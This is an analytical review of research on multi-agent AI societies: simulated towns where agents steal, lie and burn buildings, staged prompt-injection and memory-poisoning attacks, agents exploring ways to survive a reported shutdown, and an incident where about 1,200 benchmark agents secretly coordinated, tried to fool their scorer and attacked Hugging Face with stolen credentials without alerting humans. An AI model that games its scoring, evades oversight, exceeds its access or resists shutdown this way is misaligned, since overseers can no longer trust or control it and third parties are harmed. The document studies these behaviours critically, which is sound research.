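Grok agents changed far more, and in the opposite direction. Akkil and colleagues compare the share of each model's actions that broke a rule in its own town and in the mixed one:

| Model | Own town | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

In the mixed town, the three Grok agents committed 10 violations in 2,277 actions. At the rate in their own town, they would have committed about 105. The researchers attribute the lower rate to a "surrounding low-violation majority", but elsewhere in the paper they describe the Claude agents in the same town as living among a "high-violation majority". The first description is more accurate, because Flora and Mira, both running on Gemini, committed 216 of the town's 237 violations, and most other residents committed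 few or none.

The Grok agents may also have behaved better because fewer neighbours hit back. In the Grok town, Blackbox punched Anchor within hours of the start, and Anchor returned the punch immediately. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and robbed it, and Anchor threatened Flora in reply. Suppose every violation provokes q further ones on average. One unprovoked violation then leads to a total of

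1 + q + q² + … = 1 / (1 − q)

With an invented value of q = 0.9, a single punch and the retaliation that follows add up to ten violations on average. With q = 0.1, the total is about 1.1. A fall in q could therefore cut the overall rate ninefold even if every agent started trouble as often as before. But Flora and Mira gave their neighbours plenty of reasons to retaliate, so a lack of such reasons may not be the whole explanation.

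The comparison also mixes the effect of neighbours with the effect of roles. In the Grok town, Grok played all ten residents, including Anchor, whose prompt calls for confrontation, and Flora, whose prompt suggests destabilising rivals. In the mixed town, Gemini played both. Roles can't explain all the rule-breaking, because Kade, whose role is less combative, broke rules in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok. A fair comparison would follow only Genome, Anvil and Blackbox, the characters that Grok played in both towns, and only over the four days that the Grok town lasted.

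Chance is harder to rule out than the gap between 10 and 105 suggests, because quarrels spread, so actions in one town aren't independent. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town had violation rates of 7.8%, 3.1% and 0.6%. Since agents on the same model differed thirteenfold within one town, the average of three Grok agents could have been quite different in another run. This spread also makes Gemini's fall from 5.3% to 4.2% impossible to interpret.

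Peer suppression therefore remains possible but unproven. Counting only unprovoked violations would help test for it, because suppression should reduce them but a lack of retaliation should not. Running several mixed towns in which the models swapped roles would also help.

### Why crime levelled off

The number of crimes in the mixed town rose quickly and then flattened. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had reached saturation or that the population had developed restraint, and they treat the shape of this curve as the main evidence for normative drift. Their post dates the plateau to when seven of the ten agents died, so a simpler explanation is that fewer agents were left to commit crimes.

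One of the lost agents was Mira. Mira and Flora had formed a romantic relationship and set buildings on fire. After governance and the relationship broke down, Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, which it called in its diary "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". According to Verdict, Mira also voted to remove Flora. Emergence AI described the episode as the first recorded case of an AI agent choosing to end itself, but it is an anecdote from one run. Agents in the town had a tool for voting each other out and a list of relationship types that included romantic partner, and their prompt urged them to hug, kiss and flirt.

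The three survivors apparently included both Claude agents. They wrote a letter welcoming a new resident called Lux, whose creation the town had approved but who never arrived. The plateau may reflect only who was left, which makes it poor evidence of drift. Comparing Flora's and Mira's rates before and after a given day would avoid this problem.

### 352 crimes or 237?

The post by Akkil and colleagues gives 352 crimes for the mixed town, but the breakdown by agent in the paper adds up to 237. The two counts may use different definitions. The paper defines a crime as a successful punch, theft or arson, while the project's GitHub page also lists intimidation as a crime. But the 237 include at least one act of intimidation, Kade's, so the smaller figure can't simply be the count without intimidation.

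Arson may explain part of the gap. The breakdown lists 28 fires set by Flora, but another passage in the paper gives 56. The higher number looks more plausible, because Kade complained on day 10 that Flora had burned 27 buildings, and Flora burned 12 on day 12. Using 56 would raise the total to 265, still 87 short of the company's figure.

The records of each tool call could settle the question. Akkil and colleagues announce the release of these records in the paper, but a June 2026 version of the GitHub page still listed them as coming soon. The unexplained discrepancy affects the shares as well as the total, because 216 violations are 91% of 237 but only 61% of 352.

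### Lies in the town without crimes

Akkil and colleagues classify punches, thefts and fires as hard violations, because an agent has to use a dedicated tool that leaves a record. Soft violations, such as lying or offering to buy a vote, happen in ordinary speech. To find them, the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to search all 70,489 logged actions in batches of 50. They then checked the cases it flagged as deception against records of credits, votes and other events.

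| Town | Flagged as deception | Confirmed false pleas of poverty | Other confirmed lies | Declared experiments | Not deception | Could not be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 29 | 18 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 28 | 7 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini | 16 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Grok | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a typical false plea, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent it one, while the ledger showed that it still had some. The Claude town, which had no crimes, had the most false pleas. It also had all 11 declared experiments, in which agents planned to spread false claims to see how the others reacted.

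The count exaggerates how common the lying was, because one claim sent to five neighbours counted five times. The 29 flags in the Claude town came from about six episodes. That town also lasted far longer than some others. Its 18 false pleas over 15 days average 1.2 a day, compared with one a day in the Grok town, which had four in four days.

A false plea can also be a mistake rather than a lie. In the Grok town, Mira announced that it was dying with no energy while it held about 15 credits, and it never recharged. An agent lying to stay alive would presumably have spent the credits. Mira may have lost track of its situation, although each prompt included its current balance. It is also unclear whether the rules prohibited lying. The paper lists deception among the explicit prohibitions, but it defines soft violations as acts that break no explicit rule, and the prompts it reproduces don't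 forbid lying.

The paper's day-by-day table shows no classifier flags in the Claude town on the first nine dates, two on the tenth, and the other 27 over the next week. Of everything in the study, this pattern looks most like behaviour that built up during a run. Agents may have learned that pleading worked, copied one another, or begun to lie when credits became scarce. Comparing copies of the same agents from day 3 and day 12, given the same number of credits, would show whether the agents had changed or only their finances.

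The lies are also evidence against the idea that bad company corrupts good agents. In the mixed town, most of the confirmed lies came from Gemini agents and none came from Claude agents. Claude agents lied more when they lived only with each other, but the mixed town had just two of them and there were few episodes of lying, so the difference may be due to chance.

Agents rarely carried out the corruption they discussed. The Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five to pay someone to harm or pressure a third party. Across all five towns, the audit confirmed only two bought votes and no completed bribes. One of the bought votes was a swap with no credits involved, and the other was for a payment that the recipient returned.

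### How early the towns diverged

Akkil and colleagues report that the towns had diverged within the first week, and they argue that early data could predict how a long run will end. The classifier's raw counts already differed on the first date, when it flagged 51 violations of all kinds in the Grok town, 14 in the Gemini town, 5 in the mixed town and none in the other two.

The researchers describe small first-day differences that grew over time. But Grok's difference was already large on the first day, which is better evidence of a base disposition than of drift, since the agents had hardly any shared history. The Gemini town did get worse, with flags averaging 37 a day over the first eight dates and 80 a day over the last nine. These counts include failed attempts and diary entries about earlier crimes, so they would rise somewhat even if agents offended at a steady rate. The paper describes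 the count of actual crimes as growing almost in a straight line.

Five runs also can't show that early data predicts outcomes. Testing that would require forecasting new runs from their first few days and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Early data can mislead. For example, an observer who judged the Claude town after a week would have found no deception.

The paper also claims that outcomes cluster around a few types, yet its five towns received five different labels. The labels don't always follow the published criteria. Only the Grok town was labelled as collapsed, but the GPT-5-mini and mixed towns also met the criterion, which is that fewer than half of a town's agents remain.

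### What one run per town can support

The researchers ran each configuration several times and report that each town's general character was the same every time. But they published figures for only one run of each, which they call representative, so a reader can't tell whether Grok's rate fell in every mixed town or whether Claude agents broke rules in any of the others. As the naming games showed, small groups can reach very different outcomes by chance.

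The study also had no matched agents living alone, so it can't separate the effect of neighbours from that of 15 days of accumulated memory. An agent living alone couldn't attack anyone, but the researchers could still have tested copies of it in standard situations. All four models were the cheaper, faster kind, and Grok ran in a version that doesn't reason before acting. The researchers write that they included the three crime tools to create "genuine moral dilemmas". As with killing in the grid world, the crime rates describe only what agents do when crime is one of the actions listed for them.

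The paper says that the study was not designed to rank models and makes no statistical claims about them, but much of the press coverage treated the towns as a safety ranking. The headline of Angelo's (2026) Fortune report said that Claude "was the safest".

Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. Its chief executive, Satya Nitta, told Verdict that no amount of safeguards inside models will keep agents predictable, and called for a separate safety layer based on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system cannot take certain actions. The experiment didn't test that remedy, because every town let agents use the crime tools and there was no town that blocked them for comparison.

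### The follow-up: towns under attack

Emergence AI released results from a second round, Emergence World 2, in September 2026. The towns ran for 16 days, and the researchers staged attacks on them. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports seven towns, while Angelo (2026), in *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows*, reports eight. Both could be right if there were seven single-model towns and one mixed-model town. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

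Techno-Science's *Diese KI-Agenten erkennen die Falle … und tappen trotzdem hinein* reports that researchers attacked the towns in three ways. They hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read, spread false information, and exposed agents' private memories to others. None of the eight towns withstood all three attacks. Some agents recognised the malicious material and warned their neighbours about it, but kept interacting with it.

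Some of the planted instructions ended up in agents' memories. In one case, an agent stored a malicious address, which was opened again about 46 hours after the attack. This is a clearer example of a change outlasting its cause than anything in the first round, and it shows why a check immediately after an attack can be misleading. But it is a single case, and clearing the stored address might have undone the change.

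The false information spread because agents acted on it or published it before checking it. Barkley reports that agents in one scenario accepted false claims from their peers and voted to "kill" another agent, although the press account doesn't establish that they would have voted differently without those claims. Their decisions had a victim, whereas a judge that adopted a peer's mistake in the one-to-one exchanges about labels harmed nobody.

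The researchers also planted a false report that human lawmakers were about to shut the towns down, and some agents explored ways to survive deletion. The prompt in the first round had told agents that their ultimate goal was "to live, explore, thrive". If the second round kept that line, the agents were following an instruction when they looked for ways to survive. La Jornada Net's *Simulación de laboratorio revela conductas inquietantes* instead describes their behaviour as self-preservation that nobody had programmed.

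Actualno's *Нова притеснителна симулация* reports that language changed in every town. Agents running on GPT-5.5 shortened their messages and dropped the grammar, while those on Gemini 3.5 Flash became wordy and full of jargon. Nitta called this clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent than his team expected. That is a strong reading, since the two changes went in opposite directions. Agents that read mostly one another's messages could develop a shared shorthand or jargon by copying, much as groups in the naming games settled on a letter. Evidence of concealment would be agents writing more obscurely when they believed humans were watching than when they believed nobody was.

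As in the first round, however, the town with only Grok agents ended on the fourth day, when its residents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate.

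## Agents on open networks: Moltbook and the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. It is far larger than the ten-agent towns in *Emergence World*, where researchers wrote the agents' roles, and its agents work for many different people. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) puts the number of registered agents at about 2.6 million, though *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counts only about 185,000 active ones. Meta acquired the site in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

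Moltbook works much like Reddit. Agents post in topical forums, comment, mention one another and vote. They do this through an API, while people mostly watch. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) notes that agents often write about their tasks and about their operators, whom they call "my human".

Those humans have a good deal of influence. An operator chooses an agent's model and instructions, and the site supplies its own instruction file. *Form Without Function* reports that 63.4% of posts went to the forum named in the file's examples, and that some behaviour shifted right after the file changed. People could also write the posts themselves. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with an API key, a kind of password for software, could post as any registered agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several viral screenshots of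 supposedly conscious agents to human marketing accounts or to posts that never existed.

### Measuring change in what agents write

Li and colleagues tested whether taking part in Moltbook changed its agents. They used a small language model to turn each post into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. For every agent with at least ten posts, the researchers averaged the vectors of the earlier half and of the later half, then calculated

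D = 1 − cos(early average, late average)

The changes were generally modest, and smallest in the agents that posted most. Agents didn't move in a common direction, and they were as likely to move away from the site's average content as towards it.

Some of even this modest change must be noise. Suppose an agent's posts have an average similarity of 0.3 to one another, whether it wrote them a day or a month apart, so the agent isn't changing at all. D would still be about 0.32 with five posts in each half, and about 0.05 with 50. The busiest agents may therefore look steadier mostly because they have more posts, a possibility that Li and colleagues partly acknowledge. Shuffling each agent's posts between the two halves would show how large D would be if the agent hadn't changed.

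Two further tests did have baselines. To see whether votes affected agents, the researchers divided an agent's posts into batches of, for example, ten and identified the top and bottom 30% of each batch by votes. They then checked whether the next batch was closer in content to the popular posts and further from the unpopular ones. On average it wasn't, and randomly shuffling the votes gave almost the same results.

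Li and colleagues also tested whether commenting on another agent's post influenced what an agent wrote afterwards. They compared up to 20 of the agent's posts from before the comment, and up to 20 from after it, with the post it had commented on. Influence should have made the later posts more similar to that post. The average change in similarity was about zero, and hardly differed from the change measured against a random post from the same day. The same-day comparison matters because two agents can both start writing about a news story without either influencing the other.

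Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence". It is good evidence against a strong general tendency for agents to take on the topics of other agents they meet, but it doesn't contradict the laboratory results on conformity. Those experiments measured an agent's answer while its peers' messages were still in its context. An agent on Moltbook may write its next 20 posts long after the post it commented on has left its context.

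The vote result is harder to interpret. Votes can change an agent only if the agent reads them, and *Form Without Function* reports that 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. If posts received nearly as few, many agents had little feedback to learn from, and the "popular" posts in a batch may have led by only a vote or two. There was also little sustained conversation early on, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, which describes parallel reactions and posts that drew little engagement.

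All three tests also measure what agents write about or how they word it, rather than how they act. An agent that began lying to its neighbours could score as unchanged if it kept writing about the same topics. The averages could hide large changes in a few agents.

### Signs of learning and of a human-like society

Other studies of Moltbook seem to have found the opposite. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that agents drift from their assigned roles towards behaviour typical of their training data, and that they shift their content towards patterns that attract upvotes. An agent working alone can also drift from its role, so that change is not necessarily due to peer influence. The shift towards upvoted patterns would be peer influence, and it conflicts with the result of Li and colleagues unless the agents were copying other agents' successful posts. The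 vote test would miss such copying because it compares an agent only with its own earlier posts.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments and found many of the same statistical regularities as in human online communities. These patterns describe the population as a whole and do not show that individual agents changed. The models learned from human writing, much of it from sites like Reddit, so agents could reproduce some of these patterns from their first day.

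The same difficulty affects evidence that agents correct one another. Manik and Wang (2026), in *Emergent decentralized regulation in a purely synthetic society*, studied 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments by agents built on OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant. About 18% of the posts contained instructions to other agents, and replies to more directive posts were more likely to object or warn. Later comments in a thread were also consistent with a first correction having a dampening effect. But a model that has learned to be wary of instructions from strangers would object to a directive post even if it had learned no norm from the site. To show learning, the researchers would need to find that the same agents objected more after months on Moltbook than when they arrived.

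Researchers also disagree about whether some agents gain lasting influence. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between an agent's karma, a score that reflects others' approval, and its number of followers. The paper concludes that agents prefer to follow those with a proven record. But karma accounts for only about 18% of the variation in followers at that correlation, and having more followers could instead raise an agent's karma, if followers are the ones who vote. Li and colleagues found that the most influential agents changed from day to day. When they asked on the site who its influential members were, the answers conflicted and often named made-up agents or posts.

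### What human steering does to the measures

Li and colleagues assume that no humans take part in the interaction, but *The Moltbook Illusion* presents evidence that makes this doubtful. The effect on their results depends on how humans steer the agents. An operator who rewrites an agent's instructions, switches it to a new model or posts in its name will make the agent appear to have changed. Li and colleagues found little change, so this kind of steering can't easily explain their result.

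Steady instructions from operators are a bigger problem because they can make an agent look resistant to peer influence. An agent that is told to post about cryptocurrency, and rereads that instruction every time it runs, will keep posting about cryptocurrency whatever its neighbours write. Lee and colleagues argue that agents with little autonomy may form a society of their operators rather than of agents, and Moltbook may be partly such a society. An experimenter could measure the effect of instructions by registering matched agents, some with loose instructions and some with strict ones, and comparing how much each group changed.

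### Twelve hundred agents on one board

The Hugging Face incident was also unplanned, but it left much better records of what each agent had read and why it acted. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and intended each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

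The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning.

Many of the agents had an exercise that was impossible to solve in the intended way, a flaw that the benchmark's creators estimate affects 30 to 40% of its targets. These agents looked for ways to fool the automated scorer instead. They wrongly believed that it would read their transcripts to check how they had reached the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

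### One disposition in many copies

About 95% of the agents involved ran on one research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They therefore resembled the copies of one model in the laboratory studies, which can all act the same way without influencing one another. They also had the same goal, and many faced the same obstacle.

The agents began cheating before they met, and they generally found the board because they were already looking for a way around their exercise. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. Personal mailboxes appeared on the board twice, apparently independently, and a later agent explicitly copied the idea from an existing mailbox. So even within this one convention, the similarity came partly from a common disposition and partly from imitation.

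On July 6, while dealing with an earlier security problem, OpenAI switched to a fresh server, which erased the messages that previous agents had left. This accidentally created a rough version of the test in which an experimenter clears every memory. New agents started running on the evening of July 7, and within about 20 hours some had again begun to communicate without permission. They had no memories of the old board and no old messages to read, so the tendency must have come from the model and its situation.

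The model may not always have had this habit. OpenAI has said that agents used unsanctioned boards during training from May onwards, so training may have strengthened the habit in the weights. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

### What peers contributed

Most of the agents learned from the board that this attack was possible, so a shared disposition could not have produced it without the board. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way in. Of the 533 agents that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

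Conformity could produce a rise this steep, but so could a group of agents that had all been willing from the start and heard the same news at about the same time. The number of agents that had already joined should have influenced others only if they were conforming. In that case, an agent that learned of the opportunity when 400 others had joined should have been more likely to join than one that learned of it when 40 had. METR traced many messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so its records might allow this comparison.

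The 90% figure is also weak evidence of how a typical agent would behave, because only a small fraction of the tens of thousands of agents reached the board, and most of those were already looking for ways to cheat.

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to label the reasons found in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
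|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the exercise's target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Nearly every case involves the scoring incentive, and a minority include explicit social reasons. The same model labelled the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and as finding solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

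These labels are weak evidence on their own. METR didn't have time to check them in detail, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out the influence of its peers. Agents can imitate each other without stating a reason, as in the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents share a group chat. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes agents there winding down for the day once one of them announced that it was finishing.

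Some agents in the attack mentioned their peers. One recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its exercise, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This looks like peer influence on a decision to break a rule, but the agent also cited the impossible task and might have continued without its peers. At least one other agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided to stay out, despite the hundreds of participants.

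### Better evidence than the joining

Peer influence is easier to see where it conflicted with an agent's own score. Agents on the board asked others to risk ruining their own chances of passing by running experiments the group could learn from. One agent promised to run one, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another urged it to keep its word, arguing that the result would "save hundreds", and the first agent appears to have decided to go ahead. A third agent, which had a very large budget left, gave in after others pressed it.

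Even these agents had less to lose than it seems, because both believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway. The second reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaborating with other agents in certain cases. If so, the requests may have brought out the model's existing disposition to yield to them.

Peers could also restrain an agent. One agent asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another objected that this would be social engineering (getting access by manipulating people), and the first agent dropped the plan. Agents that had used stolen credentials still accepted a peer's objection, which suggests that they treated the board as an authority. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

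None of this establishes drift. Agents that arrived during the attack joined it very quickly, so joining didn't depend on gradual change, and no one tested whether agents that had taken part would behave differently afterwards without the board. But some of the group's practices outlasted the agents that created them, because a later wave of agents found the old messages and adopted a method of signing them. As with the groups of 50, the practices persisted through what the agents could read.

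A direct test would give copies of one model the same impossible exercise under three conditions: alone, with a simulated board that only describes the opportunity, and with a board on which peers also say they have taken it. The difference between the last two would measure imitation, and removing the board afterwards would test for drift. Researchers could run this test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but not on the model behind 95% of the agents, because OpenAI has deactivated it.

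## Control experiments: how much reported drift is an artefact

Agents can appear to drift because of how an experiment is set up. The prompt may push them towards the result, the model may recognise a famous experiment and produce the expected result, or the agents' opinions might have changed anyway. Researchers have begun to measure these effects by rerunning published studies with different prompts and by adding control groups without the supposed cause of the drift.

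### Six requirements for a simulated society

*The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets out six requirements for simulations that draw conclusions about human society, and takes its name from the requirements' initials. The revised version (2026) applies them to 576 studies from 350 papers. The shares below exclude studies that reported too little to judge.

| Requirement | What it demands | Studies that met it |
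|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ, for instance in background, values or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do, not to figures the researcher supplies | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry something over from one round to the next | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents towards the result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | The model can't work out which experiment it is in | 37.7% |
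| Realism | Researchers check the results against data on people, not only against a theory | 36.1% |

Only 14 studies (2.4%) met all six requirements, and 91.1% broke at least one. The figure for minimal control is rough because six language models rated the prompts and their ratings often differed. GPT-5.6 Terra passed 28% of the studies, while Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 73%. The models also tended to flag assigned personality traits that human reviewers considered legitimate.

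To test unawareness, the researchers gave the same six models each study's instructions and asked what the experiment was about. The models answered correctly in 65.2% of cases. They did so in about 91% of cases for public goods and common-pool games, 84% for studies of conformity, 63% for coordination games and 25% for open-ended agent societies, the category closest to *Emergence World*. The researchers also name Masumori and Ikegami's grid world as a setting models can easily identify.

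An earlier test with older models gave a rate of 50.8%, and the researchers conclude that the problem grows as models improve. But that test covered only 39 papers, so part of the rise may come from the different mix of studies.

A model that can name an experiment when asked doesn't necessarily recognise it while playing. The recognition rate therefore shows only how many results could have been affected. To find out whether recognition changes behaviour, researchers need to rerun the experiment in a form the model doesn't recognise.

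### Five experiments run again

The PIMMUR researchers reran five experiments with the requirements enforced:

| Experiment | Change in the rerun | Original result | Result of the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of fake news | Removed an instruction to show confirmation bias | 56.1% of agents believed the story | 32.8% |
| Friends and enemies | Agents inferred relationships from conversation instead of reading labels | 60.7% of groups of three were "balanced" | 34.4% |
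| Telephone game | Removed an instruction to pass messages on accurately | Meaning decayed slowly | Meaning decayed faster |
| Following the herd | Replaced a count of others' answers with a discussion | Odds of switching answers 1.54 times as high as in the rerun | Fewer switches |
| Growth of a social network | Hid how many friends each agent had | A few agents collected most of the links | The same pattern |

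Liu and colleagues' 2024 fake-news study is the clearest case of a leading prompt. Its agents were instructed to favour information that matched their beliefs, and some repeated the instruction in their reasoning when they endorsed the story. Removing it lowered belief in the story by 23 percentage points, or by 16 when the researchers reworded both versions of the prompt. But a third of the agents still believed the story, so the instruction accounted for less than half of the original effect.

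The friends-and-enemies experiment provides the best evidence that recognising an experiment affects how agents behave. Cisneros-Velarde tested a 1940s theory by the psychologist Fritz Heider, which says that people avoid being friends with two people who are enemies. Agents that could recognise the experiment often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. In separate tests, hiding the experiment's purpose lowered the share of groups that were balanced in Heider's sense by 26 percentage points, and giving the agents varied profiles lowered it by 14. Interaction alone hardly changed it.

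Agents in the rerun still showed a consistent social pattern, although not the one Heider described. They tended to stay friends with both sides of a quarrel. Under the definition used here, a group is unbalanced only if exactly one of its three pairs is a pair of enemies. If friendship is always mutual and a coin toss decides each pair, 62.5% of groups will be balanced on average. The original 60.7% is close to that figure, and the rerun's 34.4% is well below it.

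The herd experiment is most relevant to the earlier conformity results. Its odds ratio of 1.54 means that if 30% of agents switched answers after a discussion, about 40% would switch after reading a vote count. De Marzo and colleagues' groups of 50 read only a list of opinions, and Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's agents read a percentage, so both studies may overstate how much agents conform when they must infer the majority from conversation. Their results may still apply to systems in which agents see vote counts.

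The telephone result is less clear than the researchers suggest. They report no significant difference between agents given no instruction and agents instructed to be inaccurate. Yet the estimated difference between those two groups was four times as large as the difference between the original and the rerun, which they did find significant. The larger difference missed significance only because its estimate was less certain.

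The researchers chose these five experiments because their code was available, they made claims about human behaviour, and each broke the rule on minimal control or unawareness. The reruns show that such flaws can create or inflate an effect. Because the experiments were chosen partly for having these flaws, the reruns don't show what share of the 576 studies would fail in the same way.

### Opinions that move without a campaign

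Even with a neutral prompt, researchers still need to know what a group would have done without the influence under study. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (Nasim and Fay, 2026) measured this by running every group with and without a campaign. Each group had 30 agents with different personas, and every agent read the opinions of four others. In each round, an agent rewrote its own short written opinion on a claim. The campaigns lasted 25 rounds, during which a supporter and an opponent of the claim could each deliver 250 messages. Eight rounds without campaigning followed. A separate model later scored each opinion from −1 (rejects the claim) to +1 (accepts it), so the agents never saw a number.

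If x̄ is the group's average score at the end and x̄₀ is the average in the matching run without a campaign, the effect of the campaign is

A = x̄ − x̄₀

The two runs share the same network, personas and starting attitudes. Without any campaign, the average attitude moved by −0.15 on the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and by +0.15 on the claim that vaccination has substantially reduced child deaths. The shifts on the other six claims fell in between. Starting attitudes were the same for every claim, so the differences between claims came from the topic.

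Some of the figures in this table follow from the others by simple arithmetic:

| Claim and campaign | Total change | Change with no campaign | Effect of the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR vaccine causes autism, both sides | about −0.37 | −0.15 | about −0.22 |
| Vaccination has reduced child deaths, opponent only | about +0.36 | +0.15 | +0.21 |

Without the baseline, an observer would credit the campaigns with all of the change in each row, when about two fifths of it would have happened anyway. Subtracting the baseline can also reveal an effect that the drift had hidden. If a campaign for the MMR claim had raised the average by 0.15, it would have cancelled the drift and the group would have ended where it started, so the campaign would have appeared to have no effect.

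Even after subtraction, the opponent of the vaccination claim appears to have made agents more favourable to it. This is because the campaigners, which ran on Claude Sonnet 5, didn't always argue their assigned side. The supposed opponent argued in favour of the vaccination claim in 58% of its messages. On the MMR claim, the supposed supporter said the claim was false in 97% of its messages, so the first row of the table measures two campaigns on the same side. Subtracting a baseline can't correct for this. Nasim and Fay found the problem by having another model classify every message without being told which side had sent it.

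The quiet rounds test whether a change outlasts its cause. According to the paper's main text, none of the effects moved back towards zero, but according to its appendix, the supporter's small gains on genetically modified food and 5G faded. The larger effects lasted. Agents kept rereading their own and their neighbours' latest opinions, so text shaped by the campaign stayed in circulation after the campaign ended.

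### Why the group converged

Opinions also became more alike. In groups without a campaign, the variance of opinions fell by 29% to 45% on every topic. The size of the fall had almost no relation to how far the average moved. A group can therefore become more uniform while its average barely changes, and a study that tracks only the average won't detect this.

Peer influence may not explain this convergence, even though the agents read one another throughout. Nasim and Fay assigned the starting attitudes, and in a pilot where agents chose their own, every opinion came out neutral. Agents that begin with assigned views and rewrite them 33 times could drift back towards the model's usual position without reading one another. The direction of the drift fits this explanation, because the average attitude moved towards rejecting claims that the model rejects by default and accepting those it accepts.

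The baseline in this study removes the campaign but keeps the peers, so it can't separate the two explanations. Separating them would require the matched agent that works alone. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) uses a similar comparison to define the social part of drift. It assigns agents a stance, measures how much of it they lose with and without discussion, and counts only the difference.

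*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) used agents that never communicated as a control for debate. Groups of Qwen agents agreed on an answer in 99.3% of cases after a debate, but the control agents agreed in 83.6%, so most of the agreement is not evidence of influence. Debate had a larger effect when the group started with a wrong majority. Both Qwen and Llama groups then ended unanimous on the wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% for Qwen and 43% for Llama without communication. Peer influence increased wrong agreement in these groups, but more than half of it would have occurred anyway.

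### Separating the network from the model's bias

Which way a group moves can also depend on who talks to whom. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), first released in April 2026 as *Network Effects and Agreement Drift in LLM Debates*, varied the network and the model separately. In the study, agreement drift means that agents move more readily towards agreeing with a statement than towards rejecting it.

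The statement concerned the ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship remains the same after its crew has replaced every part. Each of 100 agents held an opinion from 0 (strongly disagree that it is the same ship) to 6 (strongly agree). In each round, every agent received an argument from one neighbour. An agent moved one step towards the neighbour's opinion if it accepted the argument, moved one step away if it rejected it, and kept its opinion if it ignored it.

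The researchers set each network's homophily, the tendency of agents to link with similar agents. At a homophily of 0, agents were linked only to agents that started on the other side, and at 1 only to agents that started on their own side. They ran each of five networks ten times with two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. Both models ran on the same networks, so network structure alone can't explain a difference between the models.

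Starting from an even split, Llama groups moved towards agreement at every homophily level below 1, and moved faster when the two sides had more contact. Gemma groups barely moved. Both sides of an even split have the same numbers and the same chances to persuade, so Llama's shift is good evidence of a bias in the model.

Cau and colleagues then reduced the agreeing side to 30% and 10% of the group, to see whether groups would still move towards agreement. With 10% agreeing and a homophily of 0, Llama groups did. But an unbiased model could move the same way, because on that network each of the 90 disagreeing agents is linked only to the ten that agree, so every argument it hears at the start favours agreement. On networks with more ordinary mixing, Llama groups that started with 10% agreeing stayed mostly on the disagreeing side.

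The pattern changed when agents also saw how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. Gemma agents began to change their opinions, and their groups largely followed the opinions around them. With a 10% minority, agreement spread widely only at a homophily of 0, where all of a disagreeing agent's neighbours started on the agreeing side. Llama groups moved to agreement at every homophily level below 1, even where most of an agent's neighbours disagreed. Neither the network nor conformity explains the Llama result well, so it is the study's strongest sign of agreement drift.

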